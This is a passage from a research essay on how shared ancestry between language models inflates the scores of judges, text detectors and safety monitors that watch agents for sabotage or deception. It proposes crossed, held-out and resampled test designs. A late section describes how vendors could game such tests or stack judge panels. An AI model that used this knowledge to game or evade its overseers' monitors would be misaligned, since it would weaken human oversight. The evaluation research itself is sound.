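The model had therefore improved on the test proteins but not on proteins in general. A developer who saw only the higher test score could not tell whether the improvement was general. The benefit will carry over to real use if biologists mainly want to label proteins already in public databases, because the model will have seen many of them in pretraining. It will not help them study a newly discovered family.

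## Where the comparison with biology holds and where it fails

Biologists keep relatives of the training proteins out of the test set because they want to know how a model will do on new proteins. The same reasoning seems to apply to judges, detectors and monitors. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of software testing, already recommends using different model families to write tests, run them and judge the results. The full argument for such a rule is:

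1. Common descent leaves measurable similarity between models.
2. That similarity changes evaluation scores.
3. Developers can sort models into unrelated groups.
4. The evaluator will have to work on outputs from unrelated models.
5. Therefore, its test items should come from models unrelated to it.

### Descent leaves traces, but auditors can miss them

There is good evidence that related models resemble each other. *LLM DNA* (2025) measured how differently models behave and, as Yax and colleagues did, used neighbour joining to build a tree from those differences. Although the method used no release dates, the tree generally matched the known history, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

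Training on another model's text also leaves traces. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on text from each of three teachers. After only 32 examples, they could tell which teacher had written the text. Jang and colleagues confirmed that a teacher's sentence patterns persisted through several models' later training.

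However, an auditor who finds no trace can't conclude that two models are unrelated. Rawat and colleagues identified the teacher of all 19 students in their main experiment by checking which candidate's text had become more probable since an earlier version of the student. Without the earlier version, the student's probabilities almost always pointed to the wrong teacher. The method also identified R1 as the teacher of seven public models when it had R1's full responses, including the reasoning, but never when it had only the final answers. Some commercial models show only their answers or a summary of their reasoning, so their descendants may be hard to recognise.

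### Similarity changes some scores and not others

Judge models gave higher marks to student models trained on text the judges had written, and essay detectors did best on generators that resembled the one they were trained on. But likelihood-based detectors gained nothing from sharing a developer with the generator, and in some crossed comparisons, judges hardly favored models from their own family. Whether similarity matters therefore depends on the evaluator and the task.

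Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested a prediction about lineage that was registered before the results were known. The study looked at how 14 small models represent true and false statements. Each model read pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The difference in the model's activations between the two sentences gives a direction that separates true from false. Vicidomini calculated a direction for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as people's mother tongues or products' manufacturers, and measured the angles between these directions.

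Vicidomini then checked whether different models had similar sets of angles, dividing each correlation between two sets by the highest value that noise would allow. For example, if repeated measurements of one model correlate at 0.80 and those of another at 0.90, the limit is √(0.80 × 0.90), or about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.68 then becomes 0.80. The corrected correlations averaged 0.798, so the models arrange their directions in much the same way.

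Vicidomini had predicted that this common arrangement came from shared distillation lineage. If so, models trained without a teacher should agree less with the others. They didn't:

| Model | Training | Mean agreement with the other 13 models | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | no teacher | 0.817 | 5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | no teacher | 0.804 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | distilled | 0.789 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | distilled | 0.779 | 10 |
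| Llama-3.2-1B | distilled | 0.761 | 13 |

This is only weak evidence against an effect of relatedness on evaluation scores. The study measured the geometry of activations, not judges' or monitors' scores. It used one dataset, models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and only two models without a teacher. Each model's mean comes mostly from comparisons with models outside its family. The result shows that a model can have the common arrangement without a teacher, but not whether related models agree more than unrelated ones.

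Another comparison in the same study suggests that they do, slightly. Agreement averaged 0.861 within families and 0.786 across them. But ten of the 15 within-family pairs were Qwen models, so the difference may mostly reflect Qwen. The total of 15 also depends on counting TinyLlama as part of the Llama family. It shares Llama's architecture, but its developers trained it from scratch.

### Few models are clearly unrelated

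Some models do seem to write differently from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to each family's writing and checked whether any adapted version predicted a new text better than the original model did. None did for 68% of texts from Falcon3-7B and 75% from Granite-3.0-8B, two models with no reported distillation from these families. For six models with known teachers in the three families, the figure was between 0.6% and 30%.

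Most models' ancestry isn't public, though. Hundreds of new models appear on Hugging Face every day, and Yax and colleagues noted in 2024 that only a small minority come with details of how they were trained. Even a documented history may not fit a family tree. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models that descend from one Qwen checkpoint, some through repeated merging. When a merged model had several parents, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) kept only the one with the most downloads. This produces a tree, but a parent's download count doesn't show how much it contributed to the merged model's behaviour.

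Distillation between developers is a more serious problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies, including Alibaba, which makes Qwen, of drawing on models that included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation also happens openly and outside China. As Jang and colleagues mention, the developers of OLMo 2, an open American model, fine-tuned it on responses from GPT-4o.

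The writing of recent models fits these accounts. Ko and colleagues found that 94% of texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85% by Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and 85% by Z.ai's GLM 5.2 most resembled Claude's, while 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's most resembled GPT's. This doesn't prove distillation, because the method could assign texts to only three model families. Grok 4.7's writing also most resembled GPT's, and similar training data could produce such similarities without distillation.

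Text may have passed between two developers in both directions. Rawat and colleagues found signs that DeepSeek-R1 learned from OpenAI's o1 or from the Qwen team's QwQ-32B-Preview. They also found that the next Qwen version, QwQ-32B, was closer to R1 than the preview had been. If both findings are right, a Qwen model may have helped train a DeepSeek model that then helped train another Qwen model. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the candidate teacher models may have learned from one another.

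No family tree can represent such an exchange. Linguists have a similar difficulty, since languages borrow words from their neighbours as well as inheriting them. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) mentions the criticism that statistical methods can't distinguish borrowing from shared ancestry. Genes can also move between distantly related bacteria, but this causes less trouble for protein benchmarks because biologists compare the sequences themselves, so a transferred gene still shows up as a close match in any species. Evaluators need the same direct comparison, because a model's family name may not reveal the relevant link.

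Direct comparison creates a problem if it finds too many links. Suppose R1 learned from a GPT model. DeepSeek used R1's text to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models, so a chain would then connect GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. A method that keeps linked models together would put all four families on the same side of the split, as it would with the chain of six protein sequences. Removing R1 and the models fine-tuned on its text would break the chain, but it would also leave out some widely used models.

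Developers who collect text from the web also collect what earlier models wrote there, which links the models even when nobody intends it. Myakala and colleagues built a tool to screen training data for such text. These links are probably much weaker than those created by deliberate distillation, but even small amounts of model-written text may matter, since Li and colleagues found no share of it that was clearly safe for judges.

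Finally, there are few model families to split. A large protein dataset can contain thousands of clusters, whereas the benchmark by Ko and colleagues has five families. Suppose a researcher holds out each of the five in turn and the detector's score falls every time. If each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, this would happen by chance one time in 32. With three families, it would happen one time in eight.

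A developer can therefore rarely show that a generator is unrelated to an evaluator. A more realistic approach is to find generators that are less closely related to the evaluator than models in its own family are, and check whether the score changes.

### A company's monitor and a public detector

Whether an evaluator will be applied to unrelated models depends on who uses it. A company might build a monitor on its own model and use it only to watch agents that run on its own models. Transcripts from those models are then a better test than transcripts from another company's, because any advantage from shared ancestry will also be present in use.

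The company still has to repeat the test when it releases a new model, because a successor differs from its predecessor. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured how much this matters for probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it, unchanged, to two of that model's successors: the developer's chat model and DeepSeek's distillation from R1.

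In the successors, the activation direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on the prompt set they were trained on, which the study split by prompt type, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on an independent set. Shared weights seem to matter, since Tsatsos cites earlier work in which similar detectors carried over between models with the same base but not to models with a different one.

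This is encouraging for a company that updates its models often, but it covers only part of what a monitor has to do. The probes read users' requests, which were the same for every model, not the models' own actions. They also wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The company would need transcripts from the new model to find out whether the monitor still detects that model's misconduct.

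People will paste text from any model into a public text detector, by contrast, including models that don't exist yet. Testing it only on relatives of its training generators would therefore cover too narrow a range of models. Ko and colleagues tested part of this problem by training five detectors on text from the oldest of four versions in each of their five model families. On text from the three later versions, every detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the subject matter and the instructions also changed, the lowest AUROC was 0.968.

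Later versions were harder to attribute to the right family. The researchers' own method was 99.7% accurate on the versions it was trained on and 84.3% accurate on later ones. A family's style can therefore change considerably while its text remains easy to distinguish from human writing.

These results don't cover a generator from a new developer, because all the later versions belonged to families in the training data. When Pu and colleagues held out whole categories of older models, the accuracy of a BERT classifier fell as low as 61%. The two studies also differed in subject matter and text length, so comparing them doesn't measure how much accuracy drops on a new family.

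Even for the public detector, a test containing only unrelated items would be misleading. Suppose 70% of the AI-written texts it receives come from relatives of its training generators, and it catches 98% of those and 80% of the others. Overall, it catches 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% = 92.6%. A test with only related generators would give 98%, and one with only unrelated generators would give 80%. The argument should therefore conclude that test items need to be as closely related to the evaluator as the outputs it will evaluate in use.

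### Which parts correspond

Biologists' methods assume certain roles, and each has a rough counterpart in model evaluation:

| In biology | In model evaluation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Test item, such as a transcript | Relatedness comes mainly from the generator, not from the item's wording |
| Training set | The evaluator's training examples and everything its base model learned from | The developer often can't search the base model's data |
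| Identity threshold | Cut-off on the similarity between two models | The same value can mean different things for different models |
| Pair with two sides, such as a drug and a protein | Evaluator and generator | In a deployment test, the evaluator is fixed |

If a transcript is treated as the equivalent of a biological sequence, all the transcripts from one generator are close relatives. The 6,200 transcripts in the misuse benchmark by Pramod and colleagues then belong to a single cluster, however varied their subjects. Splitting them at random, or even by subject, would leave relatives on both sides of the split. PhyloLM instead treats a whole model as a population. That works for measuring how similar two models are, but a test set consists of items, so the transcript is the more useful unit here.

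The comparison is closest for the training set. Because the pretraining data of protein models may include relatives of the test proteins, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) recommends treating the models' reported improvements as upper limits unless the evaluation was strict. A monitor built on a general-purpose language model has the same problem. But a biologist can search the public protein collections for relatives of a test protein, while a developer who builds on another company's model usually can't inspect its training text.

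The identity threshold carries over least well. Two proteins that match at 60% of positions still match at 60% if the rest of the dataset changes, whereas similarity between models depends more on the method and the models involved. Rawat and colleagues looked for a cut-off that would separate students whose teacher was among the candidates from those whose teacher was not. The best cut-off for their own students was right 85.5% of the time, but only 53.6% when they applied it to public models, where guessing would give 50%. When they excluded one teacher's students while choosing the cut-off and then tested it on those students, accuracy was 60.5%.

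Part of the difficulty is that some models are unusual compared with all others. Tieman and Markou therefore split the distance between two models into four parts:

distance = overall average + effect of model 1 + effect of model 2 + pair-specific part

Suppose the average distance between models is 0.50, and one model writes so oddly that its distances from other models are typically 0.10 above that average. If its distance from a typical second model is 0.55, the pair-specific part is 0.55 − 0.50 − 0.10 = −0.05. The two models are closer than expected, which could be a sign of relatedness, but a simple cut-off at 0.50 would class them as unrelated.

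Whether a test needs new evaluators as well as new generators depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A developer who tests one monitor needs new generators but not new monitors. A researcher who claims that judges in general favour their relatives needs both, because a result from three judges may reflect the peculiarities of those three. This is like testing on pairs in which both the drug and the protein are new. Preference leakage adds a third role, the student model.

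### The evaluator belongs to the population

The comparison fails most clearly with the evaluator itself. A program that predicts what proteins do isn't related to the proteins, so biologists can group the proteins once and use the same split to compare many programs, apart from the complication of pretraining. But a monitor built on a Qwen model is related to every other Qwen model, so which transcripts count as unrelated depends on the monitor being tested.

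No single set of transcripts can therefore be equally unrelated to all evaluators. Transcripts written by a Llama model are suitable for testing a monitor built on Qwen, but they may favour a competing monitor built on Llama. If the Llama monitor scores higher, the result doesn't show which monitor would do better on a third company's agents. If each monitor is instead tested on its own set of unrelated transcripts, one set may be easier than the other.

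Biologists can also get many of their answers from a source outside the models. In the peptide experiments by Lavertu and colleagues, the models had to predict potency against a bacterium, which a laboratory can measure independently of the models. In evaluator tests, the labels for which transcripts are deceptive or which answer is better often come from a language model that may itself be related to the evaluator. Running code against tests, which it either passes or fails, comes closer to a laboratory measurement.

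Evaluators and generators also change the population of models they belong to, because developers can train new models on a judge's verdicts or a generator's text. Predicting a protein's function, by contrast, doesn't change the protein's ancestry. An unchanged set of transcripts that is unrelated to a monitor today could become related to it next year if the company rebuilds the monitor on a newer model that has learned from the generator.

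## Lineage-aware evaluation designs and their weaknesses

There is no standard way to account for relatedness when testing an evaluator. The five designs below are proposals, though research teams already use parts of them, mostly to test judges. The running example of the family A monitor shows how each would work. A lineage group here means a set of models that descend from the same weights or learned from one another's outputs.

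### Crossing every evaluator with every generator

The invented AUROCs below extend the earlier two-by-two example to a full crossed design with four families. All generators use the same scenarios, so the transcript sets differ in generator but not in subject matter.

| | Transcripts from A | From B | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Monitor B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
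| Monitor C | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Monitor D | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The four related cells, on the diagonal, average 0.91, and the twelve unrelated cells average 0.86. As in the two-by-two example, the average inflation is the difference, 0.05. The lowest unrelated score is 0.79, for monitor A on D's transcripts.

With more than two families, the testers can also estimate the inflation of a single monitor. Monitor B scores 0.90 on A's transcripts and 0.88 on C's, so A's seem to be 0.02 easier. Monitor A scores 0.86 on C's transcripts, so without inflation it should score about 0.88 on A's. The testers can make six such estimates from the table, and the average is 0.89. Monitor A actually scores 0.95, so its estimated inflation is 0.06.

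Awuni and colleagues used a full crossed design for their four judge families. Their 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two answer orders and four judges required 9,312 judgements. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges assess an agent's use of tools by crossing five generators with six judges at three levels of difficulty, which took 321,648 evaluations. The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of families, so at 500 transcripts per family, four families need 8,000 monitor runs and eight need 32,000.

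Having an evaluator from a second family rescore the same items takes fewer resources. In *User as Code* (2026), a Gemini model generated the answers for every system under test and also judged them. When a Claude model judged the same answers, scores on one benchmark fell by 2 to 6 points, but the ranking of the systems stayed the same. The ranking was fairly likely to hold, because all the systems used the same Gemini model and any favouritism would have helped them all. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) compared answers from two families and found the reverse of favouritism, with its GPT judge giving the other family's answers a larger lead than a Claude judge did.

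A crossed table can mislead if the evaluators work under different conditions. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), six evaluators scored five AI mathematics tutors. Four evaluators gave success rates of 0.41 to 0.50, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.26 and a Mistral model gave 0.21. Much of the disagreement arose because the evaluators received different context. When the context matched, two evaluators came within 2.8 points of each other.

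The more basic weakness is that someone has to decide which cells are unrelated. If family C was trained on family A's outputs without disclosure, monitor A's score on C's transcripts may be inflated too. The unrelated mean would then be too high and the estimated inflation too low.

### Which score to use

The overall unrelated mean of 0.86 is useful for research, but no customer needs it, because it averages four different monitors. What someone considering monitor A needs to know depends on the agents it will watch:

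| Use | Score needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Company A monitors agents that run on its own models | Monitor A on A's transcripts | 0.95 |
| A customer's agents run on family B | Monitor A on B's transcripts | 0.88 |
| A customer uses B, C and D equally | Monitor A's mean on those three | 0.84 |
| The customer can't predict the family, or an attacker can choose it | Monitor A's worst unrelated cell | 0.79 |
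| A researcher wants to measure inflation in general | Related mean minus unrelated mean | 0.05 |

A customer that uses the three families unequally should weight the scores by how much it uses each one. It also needs each family's false-alarm rate at the threshold the monitor will use, because AUROC wouldn't reveal that all of one family's suspicion scores had shifted.

The score in the worst cell tends to understate the true value because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates, so the testers should repeat that cell with new transcripts. Scores for families outside the table could be even lower. Most of the drop to 0.79 doesn't come from relatedness, because monitors B and C score only 0.80 and 0.82 on D's transcripts, but a customer whose agents run on family D will get the low score whatever the cause.

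### Holding out a lineage group

A customer may want to use the monitor on a model family that doesn't exist yet. To estimate how well it would work, the developer can build a monitor that has no connection to an existing family, such as B. Its training data can't include transcripts that a B model wrote or labelled, or transcripts by models that learned from B's outputs, and its base model can't descend from B. The developer tests this monitor on B's transcripts, then repeats the process for C and D.

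The average of the three results estimates how well the developer's method works on an unfamiliar family. Each round requires training another monitor on less data, so these monitors may be slightly worse than the final product. Holding out family A would also require a different base model, and the result would be weak evidence about the monitor the developer plans to sell.

Pu and colleagues excluded whole categories of generators from their text detectors' training data, but they didn't choose the detectors' base models to match. Leaving out one group at a time also shows whether a single group is responsible for a finding. When Wu and colleagues did this with their similarity measure, its AUROC for recognising related pairs stayed between 0.820 and 0.903. The family bias that Awuni and colleagues measured depended more on one family. It fell from 6.7 to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge,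 while removing any other judge instead left it between 7.1 and 9.1.

A holdout can only exclude the links that the developer knows about, and it may block one kind of leakage while allowing another. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an extreme case from a project to sort patients' messages in Rwanda by urgency. A program had combined 184 short symptom phrases with various openings, times and closing remarks to make a million training and test messages. One test set was a "family holdout", in which the families were groups of messages, not of models. No family or complete message appeared in both the training and test data. Yet all 114,321 test messages contained a symptom phrase that was also in the training data, and the phrase determined the correct label, so a classifier could do well by remembering the phrases.

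The monitor's developer could make the same mistake by giving every generator the same 50 scenarios. If the developer held out family B's transcripts, the monitor would already have seen all 50 scenarios in transcripts from other families. It might recognise the scenario with the deleted backups without learning anything general about sabotage.

To prevent this, the developer has to hold out scenarios as well as generators, much as biologists hold out both drugs and proteins. Suppose there are four generator families and five groups of scenarios, and the developer holds out one of each. The training set keeps 3/4 × 4/5 = 60% of the transcripts and the test set gets 1/4 × 1/5 = 5%. The developer has to discard the other 35%, because they combine a held-out family with a training scenario or a training family with a held-out scenario.

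### Reporting a curve

Deciding which models count as related is hard, so a developer could instead report how the score changes with similarity. Biologists can already do this for DNA sequences with the sorting command described in hashFrag's *Basic usage* guide.

For the monitor, the developer would measure how similar each generator is to the monitor's base model and to every model that wrote the monitor's training transcripts, then keep the highest value. The next table shows these values for monitor A, using invented similarities. It also shows monitor A's score on each generator's transcripts minus the average score of the other monitors unrelated to that generator, to adjust for the transcripts' difficulty.

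| Generator | Similarity to nearest known relative | Monitor A's AUROC | Average of other unrelated monitors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.87 | +0.01 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.02 |

The raw AUROC falls by 0.16 as similarity decreases, but the corrected AUROC falls by only 0.07. Without the other monitors, the developer would have attributed the whole drop to relatedness, when most of it reflects difficulty. A customer who knows how similar their own agents' model is to the monitor's relatives could find the nearest point on the curve.

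The method of Wu and colleagues needs only 250 prompts per model to measure the similarities, but a different method can give different results. Tieman and Markou ran PhyloLM on 30 of their models and found that it ranked pairs differently from their own compression-based measure. When both methods used the same prompts, their measure still had a correlation of −0.273 with shared errors after they controlled for PhyloLM distance. A developer who tries several measures could therefore pick the one with the flattest curve. Four generators are also too few to establish a curve's shape, and the customer's model may be less similar to the monitor's relatives than any of those four.

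### An anchor set that no model wrote

For part of the test, the developer could use an anchor set of transcripts written by people playing the agent or collected from real use. Human-written transcripts have no model lineage, so they are equally unrelated to every monitor, which no model's transcripts can be. Comparing a monitor's scores on the anchor set with its scores on synthetic transcripts written by models shows how far the synthetic test can be trusted. Real transcripts from the customer's own agents would be better still, because they come from the models the monitor will watch.

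Collecting enough harmful transcripts is difficult. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates how many examples a test needs. If a monitor catches about 90% of harmful transcripts, estimating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 145 independent harmful transcripts for a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 560 for a margin of 2.5 points. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, finding 145 in a random sample would mean reading about 1.45 million conversations. Developers will therefore usually have to stage the harm, and people's idea of how agents misbehave may differ from what agents actually do.

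For judges, human grades on a sample of answers can serve as the anchor. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored work that people had produced with GPT or Claude models, without knowing which model had helped or what the AI judge had said. The study then measured the gap between the judge's and the raters' scores for each model family and compared the two gaps. If a judge scored GPT-assisted work 0.3 points above the raters and Claude-assisted work 0.1 points above them, the 0.2-point difference would suggest favouritism towards GPT. Human verdicts can be noisy, though. Awuni and colleagues used labels from two annotators who agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

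Fixed rules can sometimes replace human graders. Verma and colleagues used a program to compare the tools an agent called with a list that had been verified without a language model. On 120 difficult cases, people agreed with the program's scores 92.7% of the time. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* uses rules to score 16 of its 18 question types, so favouritism by the judge can affect only the other two. Rules work less well for a monitor that has to decide whether an agent meant to deceive someone.

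### A table of who did what

All of these designs depend on knowing which models had a part in the test. A developer could publish this information with the score. For the running example, the table might look like this:

| Role | Who filled it | Known link to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the test transcripts | The monitor, built on an 8-billion-parameter A model | – |
| Wrote the monitor's training transcripts | A larger A model | Same family |
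| Labelled the training transcripts | The same larger model | Same family |
| Wrote the test scenarios | The developer's staff | None |
| Wrote the test transcripts and tool outputs | A third A model | Same family |
| Labelled the test transcripts | The larger A model; people checked 10% | Also labelled the training data |
| Runs the customer's agents | A B model | None documented; training data unknown |

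The table shows readers where to look for inflation, but doesn't estimate its size. Here it shows that one model labelled both the training and the test data, which a crossed table of scores could miss. Compiling it takes almost no effort if the developer keeps records from the start. "None documented" should be kept separate from "none", since most developers don't publish their training data.

Such records can reveal leakage that comparing texts would miss. Bayizere's second dataset describes many complaints twice, once in the patient's words and once in a carer's. The two versions often have different opening words and verb forms, so the search for overlapping phrases treated them as unrelated. Bayizere reports that this happened for 60 of the 61 complaints with both versions, though no saved script reproduces that count. The fix was to use the authors' own record of which phrases described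 the same complaint.

A record of leakage doesn't help if nobody acts on it. The file that accompanied Bayizere's family holdout showed from the beginning that 100% of the test messages reused a training phrase. Nobody noticed, because people looked only at the counts of shared messages and shared families, which were correctly zero. A developer could avoid this by having a program check the disclosure table and withhold the score for unrelated models if any row lists a link.

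### Why a thousand transcripts can be worth ninety

Suppose the developer tests the monitor on 1,000 harmful transcripts, 200 from each of five generators, and it catches 90% of them. If the transcripts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points. But transcripts from the same generator are similar, so the monitor tends to catch or miss them together.

The within-generator correlation measures this. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between generators. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but at an average detection rate of 90% it means that the rates for individual generators typically differ from the average by almost 7 points. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the average. For m transcripts from each generator and a correlation of ρ,

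design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95

Applying the formula for the effective number of evaluators to transcripts gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / 10.95, or about 91. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a related correction, clustered standard errors, for any benchmark whose questions come in groups.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.90 and reduced the effective sample size to 407.

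Adding more transcripts from the same five generators would hardly increase the effective sample size. It would be 99 with 10,000 transcripts and could never exceed 5 / 0.05 = 100. Spreading the original 1,000 transcripts over 20 generators would raise it to 290.

A perfect result is also weaker evidence when the effective sample is small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that does harm on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 roughly independent prompts without a failure. If a test's prompts are equivalent to only 91 independent ones, that chance is about 40% (0.99⁹¹).

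### Resampling by lineage group

The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, draws many new samples from the existing data, with replacement, and recalculates the score for each one. If the developer draws individual transcripts, every new sample contains about 200 from each of the same five generators, so the results can't measure how the score might change with different generators.

Suppose the monitor's detection rates for the five generators are 97%, 94%, 92%, 88% and 79%, which average 90%. If the developer draws whole generators with replacement, some samples include the 79% generator twice and others leave it out, so the spread of the results reflects the differences between generators. If two of the generators belong to the same lineage group, the developer should draw them together because they may share weaknesses, which leaves only four groups to draw from.

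Even with five separate groups, the interval is wide. The standard deviation of the five rates is 7.0 points, so the standard error of their average is 7.0 / √5 = 3.1 points. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five rates give only a rough estimate of how much generators vary. The interval is therefore 90% plus or minus 8.6 points, or about 81% to 99%. Anglin recommends also applying this second correction, for the small number of groups, to the sample size, which reduces the 91 effective transcripts to about 46.

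Drawing whole groups doesn't fully solve the problem. The bootstrap treats the five generators as the only ones that exist, so its margin in this example, about 5.5 points, would be too narrow. Anglin found the same problem in simulations with about 30 texts per person. With fewer than 20 people, 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Drawing people first and then texts within each person worked better.

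The wild cluster bootstrap, a widely used alternative, also has trouble with so few groups. In its simplest form, it has only 2⁵ = 32 possible samples for five groups (*Cluster-Robust Inference*, 2022). Another version has 6⁵ = 7,776, but the extra samples add no information about other generators. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that intervals like those using the 2.78 multiplier can also be unreliable when groups are few or very unequal.

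What is resampled determines what an interval covers. Awuni and colleagues resampled prompts and reported an average family bias of 6.7 points, with an interval of 5.3 to 8.4. That interval describes how the average might change with different prompts but the same four families. Treating the four family estimates (3.4, 7.6, 7.6 and 8.4 points) as a sample of possible families gives a rough interval of 3 to 10 points. The bias is still clearly positive, but its size in a fifth family is much less certain.

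Comparisons between two monitors can be more precise than either monitor's own score. If both monitors judge the same transcripts, a generator whose transcripts are hard to judge lowers both scores, and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* therefore didn't apply its design effect when it compared models that had answered the same prompts. But if one monitor is related to some of the generators, the effect doesn't fully cancel, because the difference between the monitors' scores then varies by generator.

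### Adjusting for ancestry

Biologists who compare species have a similar problem, and they usually solve it by including ancestry in the calculation. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) shows why this is necessary, using an example of 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits, such as body size and brain size, seem correlated across the 40 species but are not correlated within either group. The groups happen to differ in both traits, and a straight line always fits two points. Felsenstein calculated that the data contained closer to 3 independent points than 40.

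The same thing could happen with monitors. Suppose a researcher tests a monitor on 20 models fine-tuned from one Qwen model and 20 fine-tuned from one Llama model. The Qwen descendants write short transcripts, and the monitor catches most of their harm. The Llama descendants write long ones, and it misses more. Length would seem to predict misses across the 40 models, but any other difference between the two original models could be the cause.

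Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between relatives. The difference between two sibling species depends only on what happened after they separated, so it is independent of the difference between any other two siblings. The calculation works up the tree from its tips:

1. Take two neighbouring species with trait values x₁ and x₂, on branches of length v₁ and v₂.
2. Calculate their difference and divide it by √(v₁ + v₂), because longer branches allow more change.
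3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, an average that gives more weight to the species on the shorter branch.
4. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch by v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), to allow for the error in that estimate, and repeat.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harm by one model and 84% by its sibling, and the branches leading to them have lengths 1 and 3. The scaled difference is 6 / √4 = 3. The ancestor's estimated rate is (90/1 + 84/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 88.5%, and its branch becomes 0.75 longer. A tree with n models gives n − 1 independent differences. The researcher does the same for transcript length and checks whether the two sets of differences are correlated.

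The method needs a tree with branch lengths and a model of how traits change. Felsenstein assumed that traits drift in small random steps, so that the variance of the change is proportional to branch length. *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* (Huey, Garland and Turelli, 2019), a history of Felsenstein's paper, quotes a reviewer who called the method "a very unsatisfactory solution" because biologists' data would usually fall short of what it required. Genetic data later made detailed trees much easier to build.

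Researchers could use a tree of language models from Yax and colleagues or from *LLM DNA*, which covers 305 models. But both infer the tree from the models' behaviour, and a monitor's score also depends on behaviour. Felsenstein warned that a researcher who infers the tree from the traits under study may be unable to separate ancestry from correlation. Random drift also describes changes to models poorly, because developers make them deliberately and often make the same ones at the same time, such as training models to show their reasoning.

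Models with several parents are another obstacle, and so are models with no common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes the second problem in linguistics, where these methods can't compare languages from different families because a family is by definition the largest group with a demonstrable common ancestor. A simpler statistical model can give each family its own average, but it accounts for only part of the relatedness because it treats all members of a family as equally close.

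Generalised least squares, a form of regression that uses the expected correlation between every pair of species, may suit language models better than Felsenstein's method. Garland and Ives (2000), in *Using the Past to Predict the Present*, showed that the two methods give the same results, but the correlations in generalised least squares don't have to come from a tree. A researcher could treat DeepSeek's Qwen distillation as correlated with both Qwen and R1, and set the correlation between unconnected families to zero. Someone would still have to estimate those correlations, and nobody appears to have done so for a test of evaluators.

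Felsenstein also described a fallback that needs much less information: comparing only pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats. A monitor's developer could pair two Qwen models, two Llama models and so on, then count the pairs in which the monitor misses more harm from the model that writes longer transcripts. If length made no difference, all five out of five pairs would show this pattern one time in 32. The method discards at least half the data, but the developer only has to know that the two models in each pair share an ancestor that no other pair shares.

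### Gaming and outdated records

Anyone who knows how relatedness affects scores can also use that knowledge to get a better score. Awuni and colleagues warn that people could use their results to assemble a panel that favours one model family. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two competitors, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel.

A company that sells monitors could game a lineage-aware test by leaving out a family on which its monitor scores poorly. In the invented table, omitting family D would raise monitor A's unrelated mean from 0.84 to 0.87 and its worst unrelated score from 0.79 to 0.86. The company could also train the monitor on transcripts from B, C and D, the families it knows are in the test. The monitor's base model would still be unrelated to them, but the test would no longer measure how the monitor performs on an unfamiliar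 family.

Testers can limit this by choosing the families and the rules for excluding them before they see any results. Awuni and colleagues did so when they dropped a fifth family, Falcon, whose judge declared a tie in 88.5% of comparisons. An outside tester could also keep one generator secret, but would have to replace it once its transcripts became public.

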